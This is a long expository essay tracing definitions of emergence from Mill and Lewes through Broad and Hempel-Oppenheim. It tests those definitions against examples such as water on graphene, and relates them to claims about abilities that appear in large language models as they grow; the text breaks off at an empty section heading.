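# Definitions of emergence from Lewes to Anderson and Hopfield, and their use for large language models

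## What a definition of emergence has to settle

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts. In the loosest sense, a property of a whole is emergent when the parts lack it and facts about them do not obviously explain it. Common examples are the behaviour of an ant colony, prices in a market and thoughts in a brain. Philosophers have used the word in roughly this sense since the 1870s, and it is now common in physics, biology and the study of complex systems. Since at least 2021, artificial intelligence researchers have also applied it to abilities that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show only above a certain size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) acknowledges that there is no single accepted definition. In *Emergence* (2006), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim complained that people who discuss the subject sometimes seem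 to share only the word.

*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (Carroll and Parola, 2024) lists wetness and temperature among the properties that do not apply to individual particles. A single water molecule cannot wet a table, though a drop of water can. Water therefore fits the slogan that a whole has properties its parts lack. So does a bronze statue with a mass of one kilogram, since no part of the statue has that mass. Kim takes the statue from a survey by the philosopher Robert Van Gulick and remarks that defenders of emergence plainly do not have such cases in mind. The statue's mass is just the sum of the masses of its pieces. If the slogan covers both the statue and the water, it leaves open most of the question of what emergence is.

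Physicists quantify wetness by the contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets the surface under it. A smaller angle means the water spreads further. In *Strain-Dependent Wetting of Graphene*, Lim, Advincula and colleagues (2026) calculated this angle for water on a free-standing sheet of graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick. They simulated the motion of up to 23,000 atoms, using forces they had fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations rather than to measured angles, and got an angle of 72.1 ± 1.5 degrees.

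### Five claims

Is that angle emergent? The answer depends on which of five claims a definition includes.

- **Non-additivity:** the effect is not a sum of the effects of its causes.
- **Novelty:** the effect is different in kind from anything found in the parts.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody could have predicted the effect beforehand.
- **Abruptness:** the effect appears suddenly as some quantity changes.
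- **Higher-level laws:** the effect obeys laws of its own, which describe the whole without mentioning the parts.

Almost everyone in the debate also accepts that the whole depends on its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion of emergence as combining this dependence with some kind of autonomy. Kim argues for keeping dependence because, if a brain state produced pain on one occasion and no pain on another, with nothing else different, there would be no point in saying that pain emerges from that state rather than from some other. The five claims are different ways of spelling out the autonomy. The entry lists several of them, including novelty, non-additivity and separate laws, along with irreducibility and non-linearity, but it does not list abruptness.

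Some properties of water are additive and others are not. In an 1868 Edinburgh lecture, reproduced in Clark University's *Inventor of Protoplasm*, the biologist T. H. Huxley pointed out that when a spark turns hydrogen and oxygen into water, the water weighs as much as the two gases together, but its other powers show "not the slightest parity" with theirs. At the freezing point of water, hydrogen and oxygen are still gases, whose particles tend to fly apart, while water is a brittle solid whose particles cohere into crystals. The question of emergence therefore has to be about a particular property, since it makes little sense to ask whether water as such is emergent.

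Taken literally, non-additivity is a separate criterion from unpredictability, but many ordinary things meet it. Doubling the side of a square, for example, multiplies its area by four, and nobody calls that emergence. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, argues that the early writers never meant "additive" literally. On his reading, they called a property additive if it could be calculated from the parts, even if the calculation was long or difficult. A non-additive property is then one that can't be calculated from the parts, so non-additivity adds nothing to unpredictability.

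Novelty is also ambiguous. Van Gulick illustrates a modest kind with a purple cloth made of molecules that are not purple, and a live mouse whose smallest parts are not alive. Wetness is new in that modest sense. Kim finds two stronger senses among the early emergentists. A property may count as new because nobody could predict it, or because it brings causal powers that did not exist before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy organises its account of strong and weak emergence around a similar choice, between novelty as irreducibility and novelty as unpredictability. Huxley rejected extra powers in the case of water, telling his audience that nobody supposes a something called "aquosity" enters the new compound and guides its particles into place. Carroll and Parola try to define emergence without novelty, because whether a thing is new or surprising seems to be a matter of individual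 judgment.

A definition based on unpredictability has to specify what the prediction may start from. After seeing a spark turn hydrogen and oxygen into water many times, anyone can predict the next spark will do the same. Kim calls this inductive predictability and says the emergentists never denied it. They denied theoretical predictability, the ability to work out the property from knowledge of the parts and the laws that govern them. Huxley could not do that for water in 1868. He hoped molecular physics would some day let us deduce the properties of water from its constituents, as we can deduce the working of a watch from the shape and arrangement of its pieces.

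The work on graphene goes a long way towards what Huxley hoped for, at least for one property. Lim and colleagues cite measured angles from 10 to 143 degrees, depending partly on what lies beneath the sheet and how clean it is. They also cite earlier simulations that used simpler formulas for the forces and gave 80, 89 and 101 degrees. Their own figure still can't be checked against an agreed measurement for a free-standing sheet, because there isn't one. Even so, a property that nineteenth-century theory could not predict can now be calculated with enough computing time and good approximations. Anyone who defines emergence by unpredictability therefore has to specify whether they mean that a property has not yet been predicted or that it never can be. Carroll and Parola note that it is hard to tell an impossible derivation from one that nobody has found. Kim thinks the early emergentists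 were wrong about chemical properties for this reason, though understandably, given the science of their day.

One can also try to predict a large whole from smaller wholes of the same sort, which matters a good deal for language models. Lim and colleagues did this too. They could not simulate a droplet of everyday size, so they calculated the angle for several tiny ones, plotted the results against size and extended the trend. The method worked because the angle changes smoothly with size. Its cosine differs from the value for a very large droplet by an amount proportional to 1/a, where a is the radius of the droplet's edge. Prediction from parts can fail when prediction from smaller wholes succeeds, and vice versa.

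The angle follows that smooth trend as the droplet grows, but it changes abruptly when the sheet is compressed. When Lim and colleagues compressed the sheet by about 0.2 percent, its small random ripples gave way to one long travelling wave. The droplet travelled in a trough of the wave, and its contact angle was no longer the same all the way round. The change in the sheet is a phase transition, a sharp change in the state of a large system as some controlled quantity, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Calling an effect abrupt therefore tells the reader little unless one also names the quantity that is changing. Krakauer and colleagues do not require abruptness for emergence.

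What they do require comes closest to the claim about higher-level laws. A simulation of a liquid molecule by molecule has to follow the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics gets by with bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, and it still predicts the flow. Replacing many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones is known as coarse-graining, and a theory that predicts a system in those few variables alone is an effective theory. Wetting has a law of this type, Young's equation:

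cos θ = (D − W) / T

Here θ is the contact angle of a large droplet, D is the energy per unit area of the dry surface, W is the energy per unit area of the boundary between the surface and the water, and T is the surface tension of the water. Someone who has measured D, W and T can calculate the angle without knowing that water consists of molecules.

Carroll and Parola turn the idea into an exact condition. Let a be a detailed state of the parts, and let Φ be the rule that coarse-grains it into a state of the whole. Let E be the law by which the parts change over a short time, and F the law for the whole. The large-scale theory emerges from the small-scale one when

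Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a)).

The left side lets the parts evolve and then coarse-grains. The right side coarse-grains first and then applies the large-scale law. If both give the same result, one can discard the details at the start without losing anything the large-scale theory needs. The match may be approximate, and it may hold only under certain conditions. Most ways of discarding detail fail this test, so passing it is informative. The test doesn't involve surprise, so a property can pass it even when someone has derived that property from the parts.

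Writers who agree on every fact about water can still disagree about whether wetness is emergent. It is emergent if the definition requires higher-level laws, but not if the definition requires that the property be underivable even in principle. Much of the disagreement over emergence in language models is also about definitions, although the facts are disputed too.

### What a language model is

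A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Older models counted how often short sequences of words occurred. Large language models instead learn by guessing the next word (Vassar College, *Large Language Models*, lecture slides, 2025). They work with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

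The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. According to an explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the parameters start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them little by little so that the network's guesses improve. Programmers do not enter facts, such as that apples grow on trees. After training, the billions or trillions of parameters look as random as before, yet together they may produce stories, computer programs or answers to sums. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

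The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. It is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, −log p is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, about 0.69 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. As developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws.

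However, people mostly want models to perform tasks, and they measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The text given to a model is called the prompt. A prompt may contain a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and a large model often learns the task from these examples without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

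A scaling curve plots a model's performance against its size, data or training compute. The curve is often less regular for benchmark scores than for loss. Krakauer and colleagues repeat a much-cited example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Accuracy appears to jump, but model size doubles roughly once between the first two models and nearly four times between the last two. Three points so far apart cannot show how steep the rise was in between.

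CSET distinguishes two meanings of "emergence" in this field. In the sense taken from complex systems, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because designers specify the training procedure and not the abilities. In the newer sense, an ability is emergent only if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Unpredictable here means that the ability could not be predicted from smaller models, not that it could not be predicted from the network's parts.

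### From Lewes to language models

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci give a widely shared history that connects the newer sense of emergence with the older ones. They credit the Victorian writer George Henry Lewes with coining the term "emergent" in 1877 and with the earliest definition, in which each stage of evolution continues the stage before it and adds something new, in an order that cannot change. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. In 1982 John Hopfield brought the idea to neural networks by asking whether useful computation could arise from many simple units acting together. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities of language models as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Berti, Giorgi and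 Kasneci then note a looser usage, which equates emergent abilities with in-context learning, and end their list of definitions with the one that Krakauer and colleagues proposed in 2025.

Berti and colleagues also write that these authors' definitions "disagree less about what emergence *is* than about where to look for it". This claim is stronger than the historical one, because later writers may well have read and cited earlier ones while meaning something else by the word. We can use the five claims to check what each author meant. The starting point of the history also needs checking, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates Lewes's first use of the term to 1875, two years before the work that the survey quotes.

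The kind of evidence differs from author to author. Lewes argued from everyday and chemical examples, and later philosophers argued from what can or cannot be deduced about a whole. Anderson drew on the physics of matter, and Hopfield on a network simulated on a computer. The discussion of language models starts with papers that took up these older definitions, then moves to the test scores of smaller and larger models, the argument that scores alone cannot establish emergence, and experiments on what changes inside a network as it learns.

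## Lewes's distinction between resultants and emergents

The idea of emergence is older than the term. In *A System of Logic* (1843), a treatise on scientific reasoning, the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that causes can combine in two ways. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body moves as far north as it would have without the eastward force, and as far east as it would have without the northward one. Each cause has its full effect whether or not the other is acting, which Mill called the composition of causes. Chemical causes do not combine in this way. Mill could find no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen in water, and he pointed out that the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. In such cases, he thought, new laws replace the laws of the separate causes. He called these heteropathic laws.

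Mill treated the composition of causes as the general rule and heteropathic laws as the exception. Even a chemical compound follows the rule in some respects, since its weight is the sum of the weights of its elements. He thought nobody could deduce all the truths of chemistry and physiology from the laws of the simple substances. At best, one might deduce them from a modest number of new laws that begin to hold when the substances combine.

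In *Resultants and Emergents*, a short section of a longer book, Lewes in 1875 renamed the two sorts of effect "resultants" and "emergents" and moved the boundary between them. People remember the section for its example of water forming from oxygen and hydrogen, which The Information Philosopher, a reference website, credits to Mill.

Lewes drew the distinction between resultants and emergents in *Problems of Life and Mind*, at the end of a long discussion of force and cause. His immediate target was David Hume, whom he had quoted a few pages earlier as saying that an effect is "totally different from the cause". Lewes believed that cause and effect are one thing under two aspects, as a single curve is convex from one side and concave from the other. He took over the equation c = e from the physicist Mayer, in which the cause, c, turns entirely into its effect, e.

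Lewes answered the objection that water looks nothing like hydrogen or oxygen by arguing that people should compare an effect with all of its causes together, not with just one. Waves in the air don't resemble a sound, for example, but they produce one only together with an ear. Still, some effects plainly contain their causes, while others seem to come from nowhere. Lewes introduced the terms "resultant" and "emergent" to mark this difference.

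### Forces, heat and water

According to Lewes, every effect is the product of its factors, but we can't always trace the steps and see in the product what each factor did. When we can't, he proposed to call the effect an emergent, which comes from the combined causes "in a form which does not display the agents in action". A resultant is an effect in which we can still make out each cause's share. He thought this was possible because the causes of a resultant are all of one kind and we can measure them in the same unit.

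He illustrates resultants with two forces acting on one body. Draw the forces as arrows from a single point, complete the parallelogram, and the diagonal gives their joint effect. Lewes adds that every resultant is either the sum of the forces, when they point the same way, or their difference, when they point in opposite ways. Those are only the extreme cases. For forces P and Q with an angle φ between them, the size R of the resultant is given by

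R² = P² + Q² + 2PQ cos φ.

Two forces P and Q have a resultant of P + Q when the angle between them is 0 degrees, and a resultant equal to their difference when it is 180 degrees. Forces of 3 and 4 units at right angles have a resultant of 5 units, so the resultant is a sum only if one adds directions as well as sizes. Even so, anyone who knows the two forces can see what each contributes. Working backwards is harder, because a force of 5 units could have come from any number of pairs, or from a single force. The tracing that Lewes has in mind therefore starts from known causes.

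Lewes's next example is heat. Adding heat to heat produces more heat, in an amount we can measure. Adding heat to different substances makes one expand, another melt, a third crystallize and a fourth decompose. Applying it to the skin produces a feeling. Lewes calls the effects on the substances and the skin emergents, and attributes their variety to the different things the heat combines with.

Melting a kilogram of ice at its melting point takes about 334 kilojoules and does not warm it. The same heat would warm a kilogram of liquid water by about 80 degrees Celsius. Melting a second kilogram of ice takes another 334 kilojoules. Because these amounts add up, the heat needed is a resultant in Lewes's terms, and only the change from solid to liquid is a candidate for an emergent.

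Lewes wrote that water is unlike oxygen and hydrogen, whether they are taken separately or as a mixture, and that nobody can reduce it to their sum or difference. But he also wrote that water *is* oxygen and hydrogen, with no extra ingredient, because nothing could be more like the combination of the two than the thing that is their combination. In his view, we don't know what each gas goes through as it becomes water, and it is illusory to fill that gap with a word like "power". Huxley had made much the same point with his joke about aquosity.

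Lewes thought chemists had explained the composition of water. For him, an explanation is perfect when one can take a thing apart and put it back together, as a watchmaker can with a watch, and chemists could split water into its two gases and recombine them. But they could not follow the process by which the gases became water, so he classed water as an emergent.

### Adding and tracing

The section contains two tests for an emergent. We cannot trace how its causes produced it, and it is not a sum or difference of them. The tests can disagree. Connect a resistor of 6 ohms and one of 3 ohms side by side in a circuit, and their joint resistance R follows from

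1/R = 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2,

so R is 2 ohms, less than either resistor alone. Two is neither the sum nor the difference of 6 and 3, yet it is easy to see what each resistor contributes. If one adds conductances, which are the reciprocals of resistances, the effect becomes a plain sum again. Whether an effect counts as additive can depend on which quantity one decides to add.

Lewes more likely had tracing in mind. He uses it to introduce the term, and he returns to it when he hopes that a formula may some day capture the steps that nobody can yet see, but "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". Such a formula need not be a sum. Kim suggests that the early writers used "additive" loosely, for anything one could calculate from the parts. This reading fits Lewes's remark about the formula but is hard to square with his flat statement that every resultant is a sum or a difference.

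Of the five claims that a definition of emergence may include, Lewes relies mainly on unpredictability given what people know at the time. He also notes that heat has "qualitatively unlike" effects on different substances, which is the modest kind of novelty. His definition does not involve abruptness or higher-level laws.

Lewes held that all effects, including emergents, are the consequences of their components. He wrote that if all effects were simple resultants, our power of deduction would be almost absolute. In his view we cannot calculate emergents, but he does not suggest that their causes fail to determine them. The Information Philosopher's summary makes his claim bolder, saying that mathematical laws would completely determine everything if all effects were only the consequences of their components.

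### Emergents that stop being emergents

If an emergent is an effect that we cannot trace, it stops being one when somebody traces it. This has happened to one of Lewes's examples. Gold stays unchanged in hydrochloric acid or nitric acid alone, but it turns into a chloride in a mixture of the two, and Lewes asked who could have foreseen that. Chemists now know that the nitric acid strips electrons from the gold, and that chloride from the hydrochloric acid binds the gold ions as they form, which keeps the reaction from stalling. Gold behaves as it did in 1875, so whether the reaction counts as emergent under this definition depends on what chemists know.

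The contact angle of water on graphene is harder to classify. Lim and colleagues calculated it from forces between atoms, which puts hydrogen, oxygen and carbon into common units, much as Lewes hoped. But Lewes also wanted to see how each factor contributed to the product, and a simulation of thousands of atoms can give the right angle without showing its users why it is right. Lewes had no reason in 1875 to separate calculating an effect from understanding it, and his definition doesn't settle which of the two makes an effect a resultant.

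In this sense, calling an effect "emergent" is like calling a problem "unsolved", because it depends partly on what the people studying it know. A chemist in 1875 and a chemist today can disagree about whether an effect is emergent without either being wrong. The word is still usable, but it cannot mark a permanent division in nature between emergent and non-emergent effects.

### Is everything an emergent?

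A few lines after the example of the gold, Lewes greatly widens the class of emergents. If one agent has the value x and another the value y, he says, their joint effect is x + y only if nothing else interferes, and something nearly always does. We leave it out of the calculation because it is too small or doesn't matter for our purpose. Strictly speaking, "the real effect is always an emergent", because nobody knows all the factors accurately enough to trace them. True resultants exist only in ideal constructions, such as problems in geometry, where we define the factors ourselves.

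This undermines one of his own illustrations. He had listed a planet's orbit among the resultants, as the product of the planet's forward motion and its motion towards the sun. But the other planets also pull on it, and in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the pull of all the known bodies could explain. The excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier suspected that unknown matter near the sun was the cause, but the error was in the law of gravity, which Einstein replaced in 1915. By the strict standard, Mercury's orbit was therefore an emergent in 1875, just as water was.

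The term "emergent" is not much use if it applies to every effect. The natural fix is to allow for approximation and call an effect a resultant when its known causes account for it closely enough. Orbits then count as resultants again, and water, given what was known in 1875, remains an emergent, which is clearly what Lewes wanted. But the boundary then depends on how much accuracy one asks for, as well as on what one knows.

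Even if approximation is allowed, Lewes's definition still counts an effect as emergent for two different reasons. People may fail to trace the effect because they don't know how its causes combine, as with water, or because they have missed one of the causes, as Le Verrier supposed with Mercury. The first kind of ignorance calls for a theory, and the second for a more complete list of causes.

Lewes's emergents are far more common than Mill's heteropathic laws, and much less mysterious. Mill thought heteropathic laws were exceptional, whereas Lewes thought that most effects are emergents and that, strictly speaking, all of them are. Mill also denied that anyone could deduce the whole of chemistry from the simple substances, but Lewes called it "no extravagant hope" that we would one day know how agents modify each other when they combine to form a product.

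### The sentence about stages of evolution

The definition that Berti and colleagues attribute to Lewes does not include his distinction between resultants and emergents. It is a sentence about the fixed order of stages in evolution, where each stage is "at once an emergence and a continuance". Their survey dates both the sentence and the coinage of the term "emergence" to 1877.

The title page of the London edition of Lewes's *Problems of Life and Mind*, First Series, volume two, is dated 1875, and The Information Philosopher places his definition of an emergent on page 412 of that volume. The definition was about tracing causes. Dating the coinage to 1877 is therefore two years too late.

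The attribution of the sentence about stages to Lewes relies on the survey by Berti and colleagues, which gives his name and a year but no page number. The idea is certainly his, because it appears in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (preface dated March 1877). Near the beginning, Lewes writes that living things grow and decay through a series of stages, each "the indispensable condition of its successor", and that none ever appears "except in its serial order". He later writes that a muscle or a bone forms in successive stages, all of them necessary, and that none can be transposed.

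Lewes was writing there about how embryos develop. Some earlier naturalists had supposed that the germ contains the whole organism in miniature, which only has to grow. Others thought that a plan or Idea guides the growing parts towards their final form. Lewes defended epigenesis, the theory that each new part develops out of an earlier part and then gives rise to a later one. Bone was a favourite example of his. The mother's blood supplies all the material the foetus needs for bone, but the foetus cannot make bone until it has developed far enough, and true bone almost always needs cartilage to form first.

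Lewes also used an observation of his own to argue against the guiding Idea. One of his tritons, a kind of newt, bit off a female's leg, and the leg that replaced it was twisted and useless. Lewes cut it off, and within weeks a normal one grew. He asked what had directed the growth of the deformed leg if an Idea had directed the growth of the normal one. The case shows that conditions during growth affect what grows, which he needed for the view that each stage depends on the last. It doesn't rule out a guiding Idea, since a believer could reply that bad conditions sometimes thwart it.

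A claim about the order of stages neither implies nor follows from a claim about whether we can trace causes. We can know that cartilage comes before bone without knowing how bone replaces it. We can also trace some effects in which order makes no difference. For example, a body that moves three metres north and then four metres east ends up in the same place if it moves east first. Order also makes no difference when gold dissolves in the mixed acids, since either acid can be poured first, but nobody in 1875 could trace how the gold dissolves.

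Explanation also affects the two claims differently. If bone must follow cartilage, it will still have to do so after biologists have explained every step. But an effect no longer counts as an emergent in Lewes's 1875 sense once somebody explains it. Similarly, finding that a language model's abilities always appear in the same order during training would support a claim like the one about stages, but it would not show whether anyone can trace those abilities to the workings of the network.

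Lewes was probably no longer using "resultant" and "emergent" in their technical senses in 1877. In *The Physical Basis of Mind*, he describes a whole that is very unlike the sum of its items, compares it to water, and calls it a "resultant", although water had been his leading example of an emergent two years earlier. He also uses the verb "emerge" in its everyday sense, as when he writes of a new form of animal emerging. Even the 1875 section opens by calling every effect the resultant of its components, before he narrows the word. His use of the noun "emergence" in a sentence about evolution is therefore weak evidence that he was defining anything. Other writers also made little use of his proposal until the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan revived the word some forty years later.

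### What the examples can establish

Lewes argues almost entirely from examples, and one clear example of each kind is enough to draw the distinction. Two forces combining along a diagonal and gold dissolving in mixed acids, as chemists understood it in 1875, show that we can deduce some effects from their causes but not others. The examples do not support his further claim that most effects are emergents. To support that, he would have needed a way to count effects and a reason to think his examples were typical.

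No number of examples can show that an effect is beyond explanation. Lewes asks who, before experiment, could have discerned nitric acid in nitrogen and oxygen. Nobody could have in 1875, but that only reflects what people knew at the time. Even if a hundred effects are untraced today, somebody might trace them all within a century. Proving that nobody ever will requires an argument about what any derivation from the parts could include and must leave out. Lewes gives no such argument for water, and he expected its properties to be explained eventually.

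Lewes went further in the case of living things, collecting examples of tissue that does not behave as chemicals do in a laboratory. An amoeba resists diffusion while it is alive, but swells and bursts when it dies. The physiologist Ranke had found that a living nerve takes up 10 per cent of potash salts but less than 1 per cent of soda salts at the same concentration. Lewes thought that such facts counted against deducing life from physical and chemical laws.

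By the same reasoning, though, they show only that the laws chemists had found for dead matter did not apply unchanged to living matter. Lewes refused to infer a vital force from them. When a compound of iron and lead is melted with sulphur, he wrote, the sulphur unites with the iron first, and with the lead only after the iron has taken up its full share. Nobody concludes that a "Crucible Principle" keeps the lead from reacting. The iron is just one more condition affecting what reacts, and so are the special arrangements inside an organism.

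Lewes even thought that chemists might one day make a living cell. If they did, he thought, biology would remain a separate science, because organisms would still do things that nothing else does, such as keeping their structure by constantly replacing their own material. On this view, a thing can be distinctive even if its distinctness comes entirely from a complicated arrangement of ordinary causes. Unlike the emergence of water, this distinctness would remain even after a complete explanation. Lewes described it without using the word "emergent".

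## Philosophers after Lewes: laws that cannot be deduced and behaviour that must be simulated

C. Lloyd Morgan (1923) revived Lewes's terms "resultant" and "emergent" in *Emergent Evolution* and applied them to the whole history of nature, with organisms as one of his chief examples. In his account, new kinds of atoms and molecules appeared, then life, then mind, then reflective thought. He wrote that if all of this were only a regrouping of existing events, there would be no emergent evolution.

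Lloyd Morgan's chemical example is carbon disulphide. The compound's weight is a resultant, which anyone could have predicted before the first molecule formed. Some of its other properties are emergents, which he thought nobody could have predicted. This is close to Lewes's view, but Lloyd Morgan reported Lewes as holding, without qualification, that emergents are unpredictable before they occur. Lewes had called water an emergent only until somebody found the formula for it.

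Lloyd Morgan defended the stronger claim with an argument about levels. Suppose that events at level B involve a kind of relation that does not exist at level A, and events at level C involve a kind that does not exist at A or B. Somebody who had lived only at level B could not predict what happens at C, because the new relations do not exist yet. But new relations prevent prediction only if they also follow new laws. An astronomer who had seen only planets without moons could still work out how a moon would orbit, because the law of gravity also covers arrangements that nobody has seen.

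The levels form a pyramid because mind requires life and life requires matter, but most matter is not alive and many living things have no mind. Lloyd Morgan drew it to illustrate the system of the philosopher Samuel Alexander, whose *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920) starts from bare space-time and rises through matter, life and mind to a quality of deity. Both men rejected any special life force. Alexander said we must accept emergent qualities "with natural piety", because they have no explanation, and Lloyd Morgan borrowed the phrase.

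Lloyd Morgan and Alexander seem to have disagreed about whether emergence changes how matter moves. Lloyd Morgan thought that physical events in a living body happen differently than they would without life. Alexander allowed that a calculator of unlimited power, given only physics and the state of the universe before life, might predict where all matter would later go, but not the qualities of life and mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Alexander's emergent qualities leave the fundamental laws of motion unchanged. Measuring the movements of atoms could therefore in principle reveal Lloyd Morgan's kind of emergence, but not Alexander's.

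This doctrine combines effects that we cannot trace with stages that come in a fixed order, two ideas that Lewes had kept apart. The sentence about emergence and continuance that Berti and colleagues attribute to Lewes fits this doctrine better than it fits his 1875 definition.

### Broad's definition

In "Mechanism and Its Alternatives", a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) supplied the premise about laws that Lloyd Morgan's argument lacked. He considers a whole made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R, which he writes as R(A, B, C). All wholes with constituents and relations of these kinds have certain characteristic properties, and A, B and C can also occur in wholes of other kinds. The properties are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes not of the form R(A, B, C).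 A mechanist, in Broad's sense, accepts all of this except the claim that the properties cannot be deduced.

Broad accepted that the parts completely determine the whole, since the same constituents in the same arrangement always have the same properties. He denied only that anyone could have deduced those properties before seeing a sample of the whole.

Broad's definition differs from Lewes's in the words "even in theory". To set aside human limitations, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can carry out any calculation and see atoms. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce the properties of silver chloride without ever having seen a sample. If those properties are emergent, he cannot deduce them any more than we can. Lewes counted gold dissolving in mixed acids as emergent in 1875, but by his definition it would not be emergent today. By Broad's definition, whether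 it is emergent has never depended on what chemists knew.

Broad also corrected Lewes about resultants. Even if we know how much water each of two taps delivers per minute when it runs alone, we can't infer that both together will deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly, and if one is hot and the other cold, the volume may change when the water mixes. We need a law of composition, a rule for how the separate effects combine, and we can learn it only from experience. According to Broad, this is true even of two forces acting on a particle.

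In Broad's account, mechanics differs from chemistry because one law of composition has held for every mechanical system anyone has examined. A person who has never seen a clock can therefore work out how it will run from a description of its springs and wheels. Broad knew of no such general law in chemistry. Chemists could not learn how silver chloride behaves by studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, so they had to study silver chloride itself. He used the term "trans-ordinal law" for an irreducible law that connects the properties of one level with those of the next.

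Broad did not claim to have proved that any such law exists in chemistry, and said he could give no conclusive example of emergence. He thought it very probable that all atoms consist of electrified particles in different numbers and arrangements. If those particles also obeyed one law of composition, the archangel could deduce the whole of chemistry, including the structure of ammonia, its solubility in water and its effect on the lining of the nose, but not what ammonia smells like. Broad was certain that the laws connecting matter with smells, colours and other sensations are emergent.

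### The chemical bond

Two years later, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to the hydrogen molecule, treating it as two protons and two electrons, and calculated how its energy depends on the distance between the protons. When the two electrons have opposite spins (spin is a quantum property with two possible values), the energy is lowest at one particular distance, so the atoms stick together. When the spins are the same, the atoms repel each other. Their method gives only about two thirds of the measured bond strength, and later calculations closed the gap. Heitler and London derived even this rough result from laws that also govern single atoms, without a special law for hydrogen molecules.

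In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that quantum mechanics and the advances it made possible brought the movement down. He concluded that chemical properties are not emergent, but he also wrote that British emergentism does not rest on any "philosophical mistake". On this account, physicists refuted the emergentists' best examples but left the concept intact. Broad's definition supports this account, because Broad had said in advance what would make chemistry mechanistic, and there could still be other properties that his archangel could not deduce.

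The derivation of chemistry from physics is less complete than the hydrogen molecule suggests. Broad mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, which have the same formula but with the atoms joined differently. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, explains that such compounds also have the same Hamiltonian, the expression for energy from which a quantum calculation starts. Chemists usually distinguish them by fixing the positions of the nuclei first, which assumes the structure instead of deriving it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to deduce everything about acetone from a list of its particles. Acetone is still not emergent in Broad's sense, because his archangel is allowed to know how the parts are arranged. Scerri also thinks that decoherence, the effect of a molecule's surroundings on its quantum state, makes an appeal to emergence unnecessary.

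McLaughlin's claim that quantum mechanics led people to give up emergentism is more doubtful than his claims about chemistry. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Many writers welcomed it. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler, speaking at Harvard in 1926, listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists were recognising emergence, and in 1933 the physicist Niels Bohr called life an elementary fact that nobody can explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the decline of emergentism to philosophical criticism instead, especially from the logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science and rejected natural piety. Their evidence concerns why people gave up emergentism, not whether the bond in hydrogen follows from quantum mechanics, so McLaughlin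 could be wrong about the history and right that the examples failed.

One of the criticisms that Hilbert and Sartenaer endorse does not apply to Broad. In their account, he thought one could deduce the paths of billiard balls from laws of motion known independently of experience, and critics replied that those laws are no less empirical than the laws of chemistry. Broad had said this himself. He was contrasting a law of composition that extends to new cases with a law that covers only one substance.

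### Emergence relative to a theory

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the logical empiricists Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim kept the term "emergence" but made it relative rather than absolute. On their definition, a property W of an object is emergent relative to a theory T, a way of dividing the object into parts, and a class G of attributes that the parts may have. W is emergent if one cannot use T to deduce that the object has W from a description of its parts in terms of G.

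Whether a property is emergent can depend on the theory used to explain it, as the heat capacity of diamond shows. Classical physics treats the heat in a solid as the vibration of its atoms, and predicts that every simple solid needs about 25 joules to warm one mole by one degree. Diamond at room temperature needs only about 6. Quantum theory explains the shortfall. It allows the vibrations only certain energies, and because diamond's bonds are stiff, the gaps between those energies are larger than the energy room-temperature heat usually supplies. Diamond's heat capacity is therefore emergent relative to classical theory but not to quantum theory. Ernest Nagel made the same point about the thermal properties of solids in 1952, in a passage that Hilbert and Sartenaer quote.

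The class G deals with a difficulty that Broad had noticed. If we say that silver has a "latent" property of forming, with chlorine, a white solid that darkens in light, then anyone who knows all the properties of silver can deduce the colour of silver chloride at once. Such a deduction is trivial, and Hempel and Oppenheim's definition requires anyone using it to state whether G includes latent properties of this kind.

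This version is close to Lewes's but easier to use, because whether a property follows from a stated theory is a question of logic, and the answer does not change if the theory is later abandoned. Broad's claim fits the same form if T is the complete and true theory of how the parts behave in isolation and in other wholes. Nobody has that theory, so the claim cannot be checked directly.

### Behaviour that must be simulated

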